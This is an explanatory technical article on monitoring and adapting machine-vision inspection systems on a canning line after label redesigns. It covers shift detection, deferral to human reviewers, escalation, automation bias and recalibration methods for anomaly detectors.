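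Running both tests helps diagnose the change. If only the main test raises an alarm, the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. If only the companion test raises one, the inputs have changed without harming the model's performance. Both tests would probably raise an alarm after a redesign of the cans, but they would also do so after a wrong delivery.

In experiments on three tables of data, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, the main test detected a change in the correct answers after 116 to 190 observations on average, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. An older method that tracks the error rate directly needed 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues also tried the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which needed 102 to 156 observations when set to average 20,000 observations before a false alarm. A line that inspects 20 cans a second would reach 20,000 observations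 in about 17 minutes, so a factory would need a much stricter setting and would wait longer for a true alarm. The team later added a missing assumption to one of its theorems and says the experiments are unaffected.

The main test also adapts to mild changes to avoid unnecessary alarms. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a standard test raised an alarm when the researchers slightly brightened fewer than half of the images. The adaptive test raised no alarm in that case, but it did raise one when they strongly brightened 70% of the images.

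### Finding out whether the verdicts are now wrong

A shift is *harmful* if it makes the model's verdicts worse. A warmer lamp may change every picture and leave the verdicts correct, while new artwork can make nearly all of them wrong. With the correct answers at hand, a plant can monitor the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this with confidence bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them. Their method raises an alarm when

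L_t > U_0 + ε,

where L_t is a lower bound on the model's average error since monitoring began, U_0 is an upper bound on its error before deployment, and ε is the increase that the user will tolerate.

Because L_t refers to an average over the whole period, a long run of mostly correct verdicts delays the alarm. Suppose the inspection system normally judges 0.5% of cans wrongly and the plant tolerates 1.5%. After an hour of normal running, a redesign that makes 99.9% of verdicts wrong would lift the average past 1.5% in about 37 seconds. After 24 hours of normal running, the same redesign would take nearly 15 minutes to do so. Restarting the average with each order avoids most of this delay.

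The correct answers, or *labels*, are expensive because a person usually has to supply them. Amoukou and colleagues try to do without them by training a second model to predict where the first is likely to be wrong, and raising an alarm when the share of cases with a high predicted error increases. On four tables of data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged on new data were false alarms, although some runs reached 40%. The method's guarantee on false alarms holds only if the second model does not wrongly flag a larger share of all cases after the data change than before.

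*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method based on disagreement, called D3M. It gives the classifier a final layer that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. D3M records how much these versions disagree with the main prediction on familiar data, and raises an alarm if the disagreement on new data is unusually high. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M and two earlier methods detected. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals.

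| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images (%) | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images (%) | Camelyon17, 10 images (%) | Camelyon17, 50 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on classifier outputs | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |
| Detectron | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| D3M | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

Detectron detects about as many shifts as D3M, but it needs the original training data and has to train more models during use. D3M needs neither, but its results vary widely between runs. On hospital records of heart disease, D3M detected 69% of shifts from samples of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. All these figures are for tests with a 10% chance of a false alarm. A production line that ran such a test on every 50 cans would have 144 false alarms an hour.

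Both ideas could fail after a redesign. Every version of a model may confidently reject the label with the silver flash, for example, so disagreement would stay low even though they are all wrong. A model trained to predict errors may also miss the mistake, because the highest anomaly scores among the old cans probably belonged to real defects. It would then rate the rejections of the new cans as especially reliable.

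*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's decline with certainty without labels or further assumptions. A better model cannot remove this limit. The holiday cans are an example, since identical pictures require opposite verdicts on different orders.

A few labels can make up for this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess the missing labels and then correct its guesses with a small number of real ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

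estimated error = A + (B − C),

where A is the error rate on the unlabelled cases according to the guesses, B is the true error rate on the labelled cases, and C is the error rate on those same cases according to the guesses. Imagine that the guessing model shares the old idea of a good can, so it finds no errors among 1,000 rejected cans in the new artwork. A person then checks 20 more cans from the same run and finds that the system wrongly rejected all of them. The estimate is 0% + (100% − 0%) = 100%, which is correct even though every guess was wrong. Better guesses make the estimate less variable, so the alarm can come sooner.

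The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A third method, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test. The new method needed about 40 fewer labels than the labelled-only method, which is a modest improvement, and the settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. An abrupt redesign should be easier to detect than this slow increase in noise.

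Cans drawn at random from the whole line, before the ejector, are more informative to check than cans from the reject bin. On the illustrative line, five out of six rejected cans are good even in normal operation. Ten good cans in a row from the bin would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so they would not show that the verdicts had become worse. Among all cans, the system normally misjudges only one in 200, so two wrong verdicts in a row would occur by chance only once in 40,000 pairs. If a redesign made the system reject every can, the first two random cans would almost certainly both reveal the error, provided that the person checking compared them with the current specification.

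## When and how to hand the decision to a person

A person can compare a can with the current specification, but that person's time costs money, so the plant needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose the inspection system has a third verdict, *ask*, besides pass and reject. A review costs $0.05 and, for now, always gives the right answer. An escape still costs $50 and a false reject $0.20. If p is the probability that a can is defective, the average costs are

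pass = 50p, reject = 0.20(1 − p), ask = 0.05.

Asking a person is cheaper than passing the can when p is above 0.05 / 50 = 0.1%, and cheaper than rejecting it when 1 − p is above 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%, which means p is below 75%. The system should therefore pass cans with p below 0.1%, reject those with p above 75% and ask about the rest.

This is a form of *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the textbook version, which assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and a loss of c to asking a person. The system then asks whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. Researchers usually call the third verdict "rejection" because the model declines to classify the case, but on a production line that word already means ejecting a can.

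The range of p, the chance that a can is defective, in which asking a person is worthwhile narrows as reviews become more expensive, and it disappears when a review costs about $0.20. On the illustrative line, p is 16.5% for a can that fails inspection, so under the rule a person would review all 431 rejects an hour. If the reviewer made no mistakes, this would cost about $22 an hour and save the $72 an hour now lost to false rejects. But if the reviewer misses a share m of the defective cans, each review costs a further $50pm on average. At p = 16.5%, asking is then cheaper than ejecting only if m is below 1.4%. People missed far more defects than that in the experiments described below, so the plant does better to let the machine eject ordinary rejects.

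### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as a fixed cost. *Learning to defer* also takes into account which cases the reviewer is good at. The training data contain the correct label for each picture and the answer that a person gave. One part of the model learns to judge the picture, and another learns when to hand it over. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal policy, which is to defer when

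P(m = y | x) ≥ max over y of P(y | x),

where x is the picture, y is the correct label and m is the person's answer. If the model is 90% sure about a faint crease and the person judges such creases correctly 95% of the time, the person should decide. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the model should.

A system trained to decide when to defer to an expert can learn never to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) reports that this happened with one earlier method. The classifier's errors on its training data fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring seemed to offer no benefit.

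People's accuracy can also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system therefore tracks how often the expert has recently been right, and it was more accurate than standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. But the researchers assume that the correct label for a given picture does not change over time, which is not true after a redesign.

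### Why asking about each can fails after a redesign

Both methods need good probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. After a redesign, the estimates can be wrong in either direction, as two earlier examples show. Good cans with the silver-flash label got a 98% probability of being defective. That is above the 75% threshold for ejecting, so the system would eject every can without sending any to a person. Cans with the black label got a probability of about 2%, which is within the range for human review, so the system would send all 1,200 cans a minute to a person. At five seconds each, the reviews would occupy 100 people and cost $60 a minute.

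*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model can't reliably tell which category the case belongs to. In *novelty rejection*, the case is too unlike the training data. A novelty check could catch the silver flash even though the classifier is confident, but it would then refer every can to a person, since every can has the new design.

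An alarm on the whole line avoids both failures because it responds to many cans changing together. When it goes off, the system should override the verdicts on single cans and ask one person whether the company approved the change. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a similar idea from machine-learning theory, a framework in which the system may reject an entire test distribution, along with related methods that abstain on single inputs.

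The costs favour asking a single question. As before, q is the probability that the new-looking cans are wrong. Suppose an answer takes ten minutes, in which time the line fills 12,000 cans. On average, passing them all costs $600,000 × q, and rejecting them all costs $2,400 × (1 − q). If the question costs $120 in staff time and handling (an invented figure), that is one cent a can, a fifth of the cost of reviewing them one by one. Asking is then the cheapest option whenever q is between 0.02% and 95%.

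### The escalation sequence

*Escalation* means passing a decision from the system to a person with the authority to make it. The sequence below is a proposal based on these costs, not an established industry procedure.

1. **Hold the units.** The line's controller sends every can to a holding area, including those that the camera passes, because a classifier may be passing the wrong cans. Ejected cans go there too instead of into the scrap bin. Staff add the cans filled shortly before the alarm, since the change began before the system detected it.
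2. **Freeze replacement orders and machine adjustments.** The software does this at the same moment, without waiting for a person, because neither action has a natural limit.
3. **Show the evidence.** The screen shows a few cans picked at random before the ejector, next to the production order and the approved artwork. The message should be that the cans look different from the stored design, not that they are defective.
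4. **Decide.** The person answers "approved", "not approved" or "cannot tell". The last answer passes the question to a second person and leaves the hold in place.
5. **Record the decision.** The record includes the person's name, the time, the pictures, the order number, the artwork version and the reason.
6. **Release or scrap.** If the company approved the change, the cans go past the camera again with the new design as the reference, and the sound ones ship. If it didn't, staff scrap the cans and find out how they reached the line. Either way, someone removes the episode's rejects from the planning data before lifting the freeze, so that they don't inflate the next order.

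The held cans need a second pass in front of the camera because a label with approved artwork can still be torn. About 12 of the 12,000 cans would be defective, and shipping the batch unchecked would cost $600, which is still less than the $2,400 for scrapping it.

In step 3, choosing what evidence to show matters as much as choosing who sees it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both the expert and the information the expert receives, taking into account the cost of each. For a suspected redesign, the person needs to see the order and the approved artwork rather than more pictures of the can.

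### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

The line operator needs the authority to hold cans or stop the line without asking anyone, because both have limited costs. Releasing the cans requires someone who can look up artwork approvals and overrule the production schedule, such as a quality manager or shift supervisor. The planner who entered the order is a poor choice, since the mistake may be in the order record. For the same reason, whoever releases the cans should check the artwork approval itself and not just whether the cans match the order.

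The system should never treat an unanswered alarm as approval. Releasing the cans by default could lead to another delivery like High Noon's, while scrapping them by default would throw away cans with a good redesign. Instead, the software could call a deputy after five minutes and stop the line after ten, which caps the held stock at 12,000 cans. The hold and the freeze stay in place until someone decides.

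This default becomes expensive if nobody on the night shift has the authority to answer. Eight idle hours would mean 576,000 fewer cans, worth up to $115,200. The plant therefore needs a named person and a deputy on every shift, even if they only answer by phone.

### What a hold, a stop and a false alarm cost

The table compares four responses to an approved redesign that nobody has entered in the inspection system. The last row shows the earlier case of a 20,000-can order with a 95% reject rate.

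| Response | Cans | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for ten minutes, then release | 12,000 held | $120, with $2,400 of stock tied up |
| Scrap every reject for ten minutes | 12,000 scrapped | $2,400 |
| Stop the line for ten minutes | 12,000 not made | Up to $2,400 |
| Replace rejects automatically | 380,000 surplus | $76,000 |

The surplus takes more than five hours of line time to build up, so even a slow answer prevents most of it. A stop costs less than the table shows if the plant can make up the lost production later.

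If the cans turn out to be wrong, running for ten more minutes wastes $2,400 of cans that a stop would have saved. If stopping for that time would lose output worth the same amount, the plant should keep running when a redesign seems more likely than a wrong delivery, and stop otherwise.

False alarms make stopping the line a bad automatic response. With an alarm limit of nine rejects in 500 cans, a false alarm occurs every 1.9 hours, and stopping for ten minutes each time would cost about $30,000 a day. Raising the limit to 12 rejects reduces this to about $545 a day, but after 140 days the stops would still have cost as much as the $76,000 surplus. If each false alarm at the higher limit led only to a hold, which costs $120, it would take more than seven years for the holds to cost that much.

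### Experiments with heatmaps

Many inspection systems can show a heatmap of the area that raised the score, and it seems natural to show this to the person who decides. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested this at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The final sample was 48 factory workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards approved.

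| | Balanced accuracy (%) | Defects found (%) | Wrong AI verdicts overruled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with score only | 88.6 | 82.0 | 86.4 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3 | 93.0 | 96.9 |
| AI alone | 95.6 | 92.9 | – |

The heatmap raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and workers took about five seconds per picture with or without it. Workers without the heatmap did worse than the AI alone, partly because they overruled the AI's correct verdicts more often than those with the heatmap.

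However, the study tests only occasional errors. The AI's published rates imply about five wrong verdicts in the 200 pictures, whereas nearly every verdict may be wrong after a redesign. The workers also knew the boards well, so they could recognise a harmless area when the heatmap marked one. On a redesigned can, the heatmap would mark the green stripe, which really is different. A worker who didn't know about the redesign could easily take that mark as confirmation of an error, so the approved artwork should appear beside the heatmap.

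Heatmaps also helped less with correcting the AI's errors in the same team's second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while those without overruled 57.7%.

A heatmap that marks the wrong place can do serious harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory, each with 30 people from a university participant pool. Participants had five seconds to find a flaw in a mould of 81 bars. They always saw a verdict from a simulated AI, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed flaw.

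In the second experiment, which used only faint fractures, a correctly placed box cut errors from 32.7% to 1.9%. When the AI correctly reported a flaw but the box marked an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that participants then looked at the real flaw in only 53.6% of cases, down from 74.9% without a box. The effect on errors was in the same direction in the first experiment but smaller, at about 10 percentage points. When the AI reported a flaw in a flawless mould, the box made no significant difference to errors.

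A torn can with the new artwork poses a similar problem to the misplaced box. The stripe has the highest score, so the heatmap may draw the reviewer's attention away from the tear. The person who approves the artwork should therefore not be the only check for damage.

### Over-trust in a reliable system

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. People may do this even when they seem to be checking carefully. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly checked first, with the defects it found already marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the pictures, then missed five in the rest.

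Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost all of each board and took about the same time, so a log of their activity would not have shown the difference. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked less attentively. The sample is small, and the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

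In one study, two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. If a plant wants a second opinion on a redesign, the second person should judge it before seeing the first person's answer.

Telling people to be sceptical may not be enough. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people either classified geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then dropped in steps to 45% before recovering. While the advice was bad, performance fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 on d′, a measure that is 0 for guessing and rises as people separate the two categories better. Participants noticed the decline, since their reported trust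 fell, but many still followed the advice. In half of the conditions, participants were told to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but this did not improve performance overall.

Factory staff may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of professionals doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of this bias, or none.

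Both answers on the screen should take the same effort, and neither should be selected in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If "not approved" opens a long form and "approved" takes one click, tired supervisors will probably approve too much.

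### Ignored alarms

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning, especially after many false ones. In computer security, this is called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes much of it to the rarity of real attacks.

Unannounced changes to a product are rare. If ten reach the line each year, a limit of nine rejects produces about 4,600 false alarms a year, so only one alarm in roughly 460 is real. A limit of 12 rejects produces about 83 false alarms a year, so one alarm in nine is real and the operator has much more reason to respond.

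*Evidence of Absence* (2026), a paper on warning drivers of hidden hazards, recommends setting the limit by how many false alarms a person can handle. In its tests, permitted false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5% meant 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. These counts are rough because they come from only about six minutes of such driving, but they show that a small percentage can mean more alarms than a person can handle. A plant could use its own records to convert percentages in the same way and choose a limit in alarms per week.

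The redesign alarm should also have its own sound and screen, so operators don't confuse it with the 431 ordinary rejects an hour. An occasional drill with a few cans in unapproved artwork would show whether the alarm reaches the right person and how long they take to answer.

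## Adapting the inspection model to a new design

Once someone has confirmed that the company approved a new design, the plant has to update the inspection model, or the camera will keep rejecting good cans. The direct way to do this is to build a new reference from photographs of good cans with the new artwork. Much recent research tries to make detectors ignore changes in lighting, viewpoint or background. That helps when a lamp ages, but a detector that also ignored new artwork could no longer catch cans with the wrong artwork.

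### Removing harmless variation

*NFAD* removes the effects of imaging conditions from a picture's features before scoring it. It needs no pictures from the new conditions and no labelled defects. The method has four steps:

1. The software takes a picture of a good unit and makes altered copies. Some are brighter, darker, warmer in colour or unevenly lit, and others have a new background.
2. A fixed network computes features for the original and for each copy, and the software subtracts one set from the other. Both pictures show the same unit, so the difference comes from the alteration.
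3. The software finds the 32 directions, out of 768, in which these differences are largest. They form the columns of a matrix V.
4. At inspection, r is the difference between the teacher's and the student's features for a patch. The software subtracts the part of r that lies in those directions:

r′ = r − VVᵀr.

In an invented example with two features, a brighter lamp changes only the first, so the software removes that feature and keeps the threshold at 1.5.

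| Can | r | Score before | Score after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, under a brighter lamp | (3, 0.4) | 3.0 | 0.4 | Pass |
| Torn | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 4.0 | Reject |
| Slightly darkened by a stain | (2, 0.5) | 2.1 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Good, in new artwork | (2, 6) | 6.3 | 6.0 | Reject |

The correction stops the false reject under the brighter lamp and still catches the tear. But it hardly helps with the new artwork, and it lets the stained can through because the stain looks much like a change in lighting.

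Real defects overlap with lighting changes too, so the method discards some evidence of defects. *NFAD* measures the share of the squared length of r that lies in the removed directions. For defective patches, this share is 42.0% on the AeBAD-S blades, 46.5% on MVTec AD and 36.5% on VisA, compared with about 4.2% for 32 random directions. The removed directions also contain about half or more of the average difference between defective and good patches.

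Detection still improves because good patches lose a similar share. Before the correction, r was about twice as long for defective patches as for good ones, and the correction changed this ratio by only about 2% to 5% in each of the four test conditions. The whole correction raised the AUROC from 86.7% to 91.0% on the blades and from 98.3% to 99.0% on the easier MVTec AD pictures. These are averages, so a particular type of defect could still become harder to detect.

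The heatmap needs a gentler correction because it has to show where a defect is. Here the software keeps the quarter of the directions with the most local effects, and it removes less when the unusual patches are concentrated in one place. Doubling the number of directions from 32 to 64 raised the AUROC on the blades slightly, to 91.4%, but lowered the AU-PRO score for the heatmaps from 90.8% to 90.0%.

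*NFAD* tested changes in background, lighting and viewpoint, and computer-generated changes in brightness, contrast, blur and noise, but not changes in artwork. An engineer could add redesigned labels to the altered copies in step 1 so that the software learns to ignore the redesign, but it might then miss a wrong label too. One of the existing alterations makes pictures warmer by strengthening red and weakening blue, so a plant that distinguishes flavours by similar shades should check that the corrected detector can still tell them apart.

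### Separating broad changes from local ones

Muhamath's method, ShiftSplit-AD, doesn't specify in advance which changes are harmless. It looks for a pattern within each picture, on the idea that a change in lighting affects many patches in related ways while a defect affects only a few. For each of 256 patches, the software subtracts the nearest stored vector of a good patch. It stacks the differences in a table R, with one row per patch, and splits the table into two parts:

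R ≈ L + S.

L holds patterns that many patches share, and S holds large differences in individual patches. The software finds them by minimising

½‖R − L − S‖² + 10‖L‖* + 8 Σ‖Sᵢ‖,

where ‖L‖* is small if a few patterns explain L, and ‖Sᵢ‖ is the length of row i of S. The last term clears most rows of S. If L leaves a difference of length 10 in some patch, S keeps 2 of it, and if L leaves less than 8, S keeps nothing. The anomaly score is the average of the five longest rows of S.

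With the threshold set in the same way, the method cut the false-reject rate on the noisy bottle pictures from 100% to 5%. But Muhamath had used the bottles to choose the method's settings. On four other MVTec AD products without added noise, the method lowered the average AUROC from 98.9% to 91.3%.

On the AeBAD-S blades, the overall AUROC rose from 67.8% to 72.9%, a gain of 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 8.1). The results varied by defect type.

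| Defect in the blade | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Fracture | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Groove | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Breakdown | 88.9 | 78.0 |

Breakdown was the only defect that the uncorrected detector found reliably, and the correction made it harder to find. A plant that looked only at the overall gain would miss this loss. Muhamath acknowledges that the filter can remove evidence of defects, and his measurements on bottles help explain why. On average, about 43 patterns accounted for 90% of the squared differences in pictures of defects, compared with 48 for noisy pictures of good bottles. The defects therefore had at least as much shared structure as the noise that L was supposed to absorb.

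Muhamath also tried a compromise score that weights S at 75% and L at 25%. It recovered most of the loss on the four MVTec AD products, reaching 97.4%, but reduced the gain on the blades, where it reached 70.8%. He suggests that a future system could use good pictures from the plant to adjust the weights.

He did not test a redesign. A completely new label changes many patches at once, so much of the change could end up in L, which does not count toward the score. A small new logo would probably stay in S. The detector might therefore pass a can with an entirely different label, approved or not, and reject one with a slightly altered label.

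### Aligning new pictures with old ones

Liao and colleagues' robust distribution alignment adapts a memory-bank detector using a sample of pictures from the changed conditions. It reduces the distance between the features of those pictures and the stored features. It measures this distance with a robust form of the *Sinkhorn distance*, which is based on the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

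This can compensate for a dim lamp, since the dim pictures should match the bright ones. But the earlier reported gain of about 10 points on MVTec AD came only from computer-made changes of this kind, not from new artwork.

If the sample contained redesigned cans, the alignment would pull the green stripe towards the red one. Good new cans might then pass, but leftover old cans could pass too, because the bank would still describe the old design. If the sample came from a delivery like High Noon's, the software would pull the wrong cans towards the right ones, so someone has to check the sample against the order first.

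### Recalibrating on two to eight good units

*SPARC* needs only two to eight pictures of good units from the current batch, and a person has to verify that those units are good. It does not retrain the network. The software divides each picture into a grid and, at each position, computes the average feature vector μ of the verified pictures and the directions in which they differ from one another. Eight pictures give at most seven such directions, which form the matrix V for that position. The software then corrects every feature vector f at that position:

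f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ).

It applies the same correction to the old training pictures and rebuilds the memory bank from them. Both sides of the comparison therefore lose the differences found among the verified pictures.

On MVTec AD 2, with its new lighting, eight pictures raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6%. Two pictures raised it by only 3.5 points and four by 7.8. On the AeBAD-S blades, eight pictures raised PatchCore's AUROC only from 64.1% to 66.3%, though that of another detector, SubspaceAD, rose from 73.6% to 88.1%. On VisA, which has no deliberate shift, PatchCore's AUROC fell by 0.3 points.

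On three detectors, the method gained an average of 12.9 points across the two shifted datasets, while other corrections using the same eight pictures gained at most 1.8. But MVTec AD 2 can include several pictures of the same physical scene under different lamps, so a verified picture and a test picture may show the same objects. When the researchers kept pictures of the same scene from appearing in both groups, the gains were smaller, though still positive for most of the affected detectors.

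*SPARC* also reports what happens when some of the eight "good" pictures show defects. The table gives the change for PatchCore on MVTec AD 2 compared with no correction.

| Defective pictures among the eight | Change in AUROC (points) | Change in AU-PRO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.8 | +2.9 |
| 1 | +11.7 | +1.2 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +2.6 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −1.7 | −4.2 |

Pictures of defective products do harm because they differ from pictures of good ones. V then includes directions that indicate defects, and the software removes those directions. Two such pictures are enough to make the heatmaps worse, but the AUROC still improves with three. The researchers suggest that a plant with few defects might skip verification if it needs only a pass or reject verdict. On the illustrative line, where 0.1% of cans are defective, the chance of at least one defective can among eight is about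 0.8% if defects occur independently.

For a redesign, however, the method has a more basic limitation. *SPARC* leaves any change that all the verified pictures share in the features, and new artwork is exactly such a change. Let f_new and f_old be the vectors for the new and old designs at the same position. After the correction, the difference between them is

f′_new − f′_old = (I − VVᵀ)(f_new − f_old),

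where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The average μ has cancelled out. In the earlier example, the green stripe is at (6, 8) and the red one at (6, 0), so they are 8 apart. If the eight new cans differ from one another only in the first feature, the correction leaves the full distance of 8, and the detector still rejects them.

If the shade of green varies from can to can, the second feature varies too, and the correction removes the whole distance between the new stripe and the old one. The new cans would then pass, but only because the detector could no longer assess the stripe's colour, so it would also miss a badly faded stripe.

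The method also requires each part of the product to appear at the same position in every picture. Round cans may turn on a conveyor, so the camera may photograph the logo on one can and the barcode on the next. V would then contain differences between parts of the artwork, and removing them could hide real printing errors. *SPARC* was developed for changes such as new lighting, and the published tests didn't include new artwork.

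### Building a new memory bank

A new memory bank avoids this limitation because it replaces the old artwork as the reference, as the H1 bank did for the holiday cans. Engineers only need pictures of good new cans to build it and don't have to retrain the network.

Eight pictures may contain every part of a simple label, but they are too few to set the threshold. Suppose the engineer scores n good cans that are not in the bank and sets the threshold at the highest score. The next good can is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 cans, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is

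1 / (n + 1).

The average false reject rate across possible samples is 11% with eight cans and 0.5% with 200, or about 133 and six false rejects a minute on the illustrative line. Any one sample may give a better or worse threshold. The formula also assumes that later cans resemble the sample.

The line takes 200 pictures in ten seconds. But cans filled in the same ten seconds may share one roll of labels, one print run and one lamp temperature, so the plant should spread the sample over several pallets and hours if it can. A person who spends five seconds checking each picture needs about 17 minutes for all 200.

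Skipping that check is riskier here than with eight pictures, because 200 random cans have about an 18% chance of including at least one defective can. If a torn can gets into the bank, the vector for its tear, (3, 4), counts as normal. A later tear at (3.3, 4.4) is only 0.5 away, so the second torn can passes. Pruning the bank probably won't help, because PatchCore tends to keep vectors that are far from all the others, and a tear's vector is likely to be one of them.

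One possible safeguard is to store a patch only if similar patches appear in several pictures. This would exclude a single tear, but not a misprint on every can or a delivery of the wrong cans. If High Noon had built a bank from the first 200 clean, identical cans of its mislabelled run, the model would have accepted Celsius cans as normal. The person checking the pictures therefore needs to compare them with the approved artwork as well as look for damage.

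The plant should keep the new bank separate from the old one. In a combined bank, every old patch still has a close match, so leftover cans with the old design pass. A can with half of each label might pass too, since PatchCore doesn't check whether the matching patches came from the same can. With separate banks, the plant can also return to the old design without rebuilding its bank.

### Retraining when the definition of "good" changes

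Many detectors have no bank to replace, so engineers have to retrain the network. Saito and colleagues found that detectors respond differently to such retraining when small defects in MVTec AD become acceptable. They chose defect types that cover less than 1% of the picture on average, then retrained each detector with half of the pictures showing these defects added as good units.

S-AUROC compares two versions of a detector, trained before and after the change, on the same reclassified pictures. The paper describes the calculation only briefly. S-AUROC seems to measure how often the old version's score for one picture is higher than the new version's score for another, so 50% would mean that retraining made no difference. The table also gives the ordinary AUROC on all test pictures, before and after the change.

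| Detector | S-AUROC (%) | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 50.75 | 98.33 | 91.31 |
| RD4AD | 65.26 | 96.97 | 89.07 |
| FastFlow | 82.11 | 96.02 | 91.05 |
| GLASS | 86.29 | 99.54 | 94.65 |
| RePaste | 86.88 | 99.45 | 94.77 |

GLASS trains on artificial defects made by adding noise to the features of pictures of good products. RePaste, the team's own method, extends GLASS. During training, it finds regions with high anomaly scores in one of these pictures and blends them into the next. Small scratches then appear more often in the training data, so the network learns to accept them.

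RePaste's lead over GLASS is only 0.59 points and depends on details of the method. Pasting the regions without blending raised the score to 87.48%, but in the reverse experiment, where acceptable blemishes become defects, it lowered the score from 83.75% to 78.26%.

Saito and colleagues attribute PatchCore's result to pruning, which they say removes rare features from its memory bank, but as noted earlier this is doubtful. Another possible explanation is that scratches vary too much in shape, so a scratch stored from one picture may not match a scratch in another. PatchCore bases a picture's score on the largest distance in it, so a single unmatched patch keeps the score high.

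S-AUROC also seems to exaggerate PatchCore's disadvantage. If retraining lowered every score by the same large amount, including those of torn units, S-AUROC would be high even though the detector had become no better at telling good units from bad. FastFlow is more than 30 points ahead of PatchCore on S-AUROC, but its ordinary AUROC after the change is slightly lower than PatchCore's. All five detectors lost about 5 to 8 points of ordinary AUROC, so none fully adapted to the new definition.

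Redefining scratches as acceptable differs from redesigning a label. A scratch covers a small part of the image, and its shape and position vary. Units without scratches still count as good and make up most of the good units. New artwork may cover most of the can and looks nearly the same on every can, so PatchCore should find close matches once its memory bank contains the new design. Its score of 50.75% therefore does not mean it would fail to learn a new label.

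But after a redesign, the old artwork usually becomes an error, so the engineer must remove the old pictures from the training data as well as add new ones. The reverse experiment by Saito and colleagues is closer to this step because it removes pictures of blemishes that are no longer acceptable. However, those blemishes were small and computer-generated. On carpets, GLASS and RePaste tended to mark the whole picture as abnormal, perhaps because they reacted to the artificial texture.

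Retraining a classifier takes more work because it needs examples of defects as well as good units. Labelled images of tears on the old artwork may still be useful, but a classifier trained only on tears in white labels may not recognise one in a silver label. The plant may have to damage some new cans on purpose to get enough pictures.

### Updating the model continually

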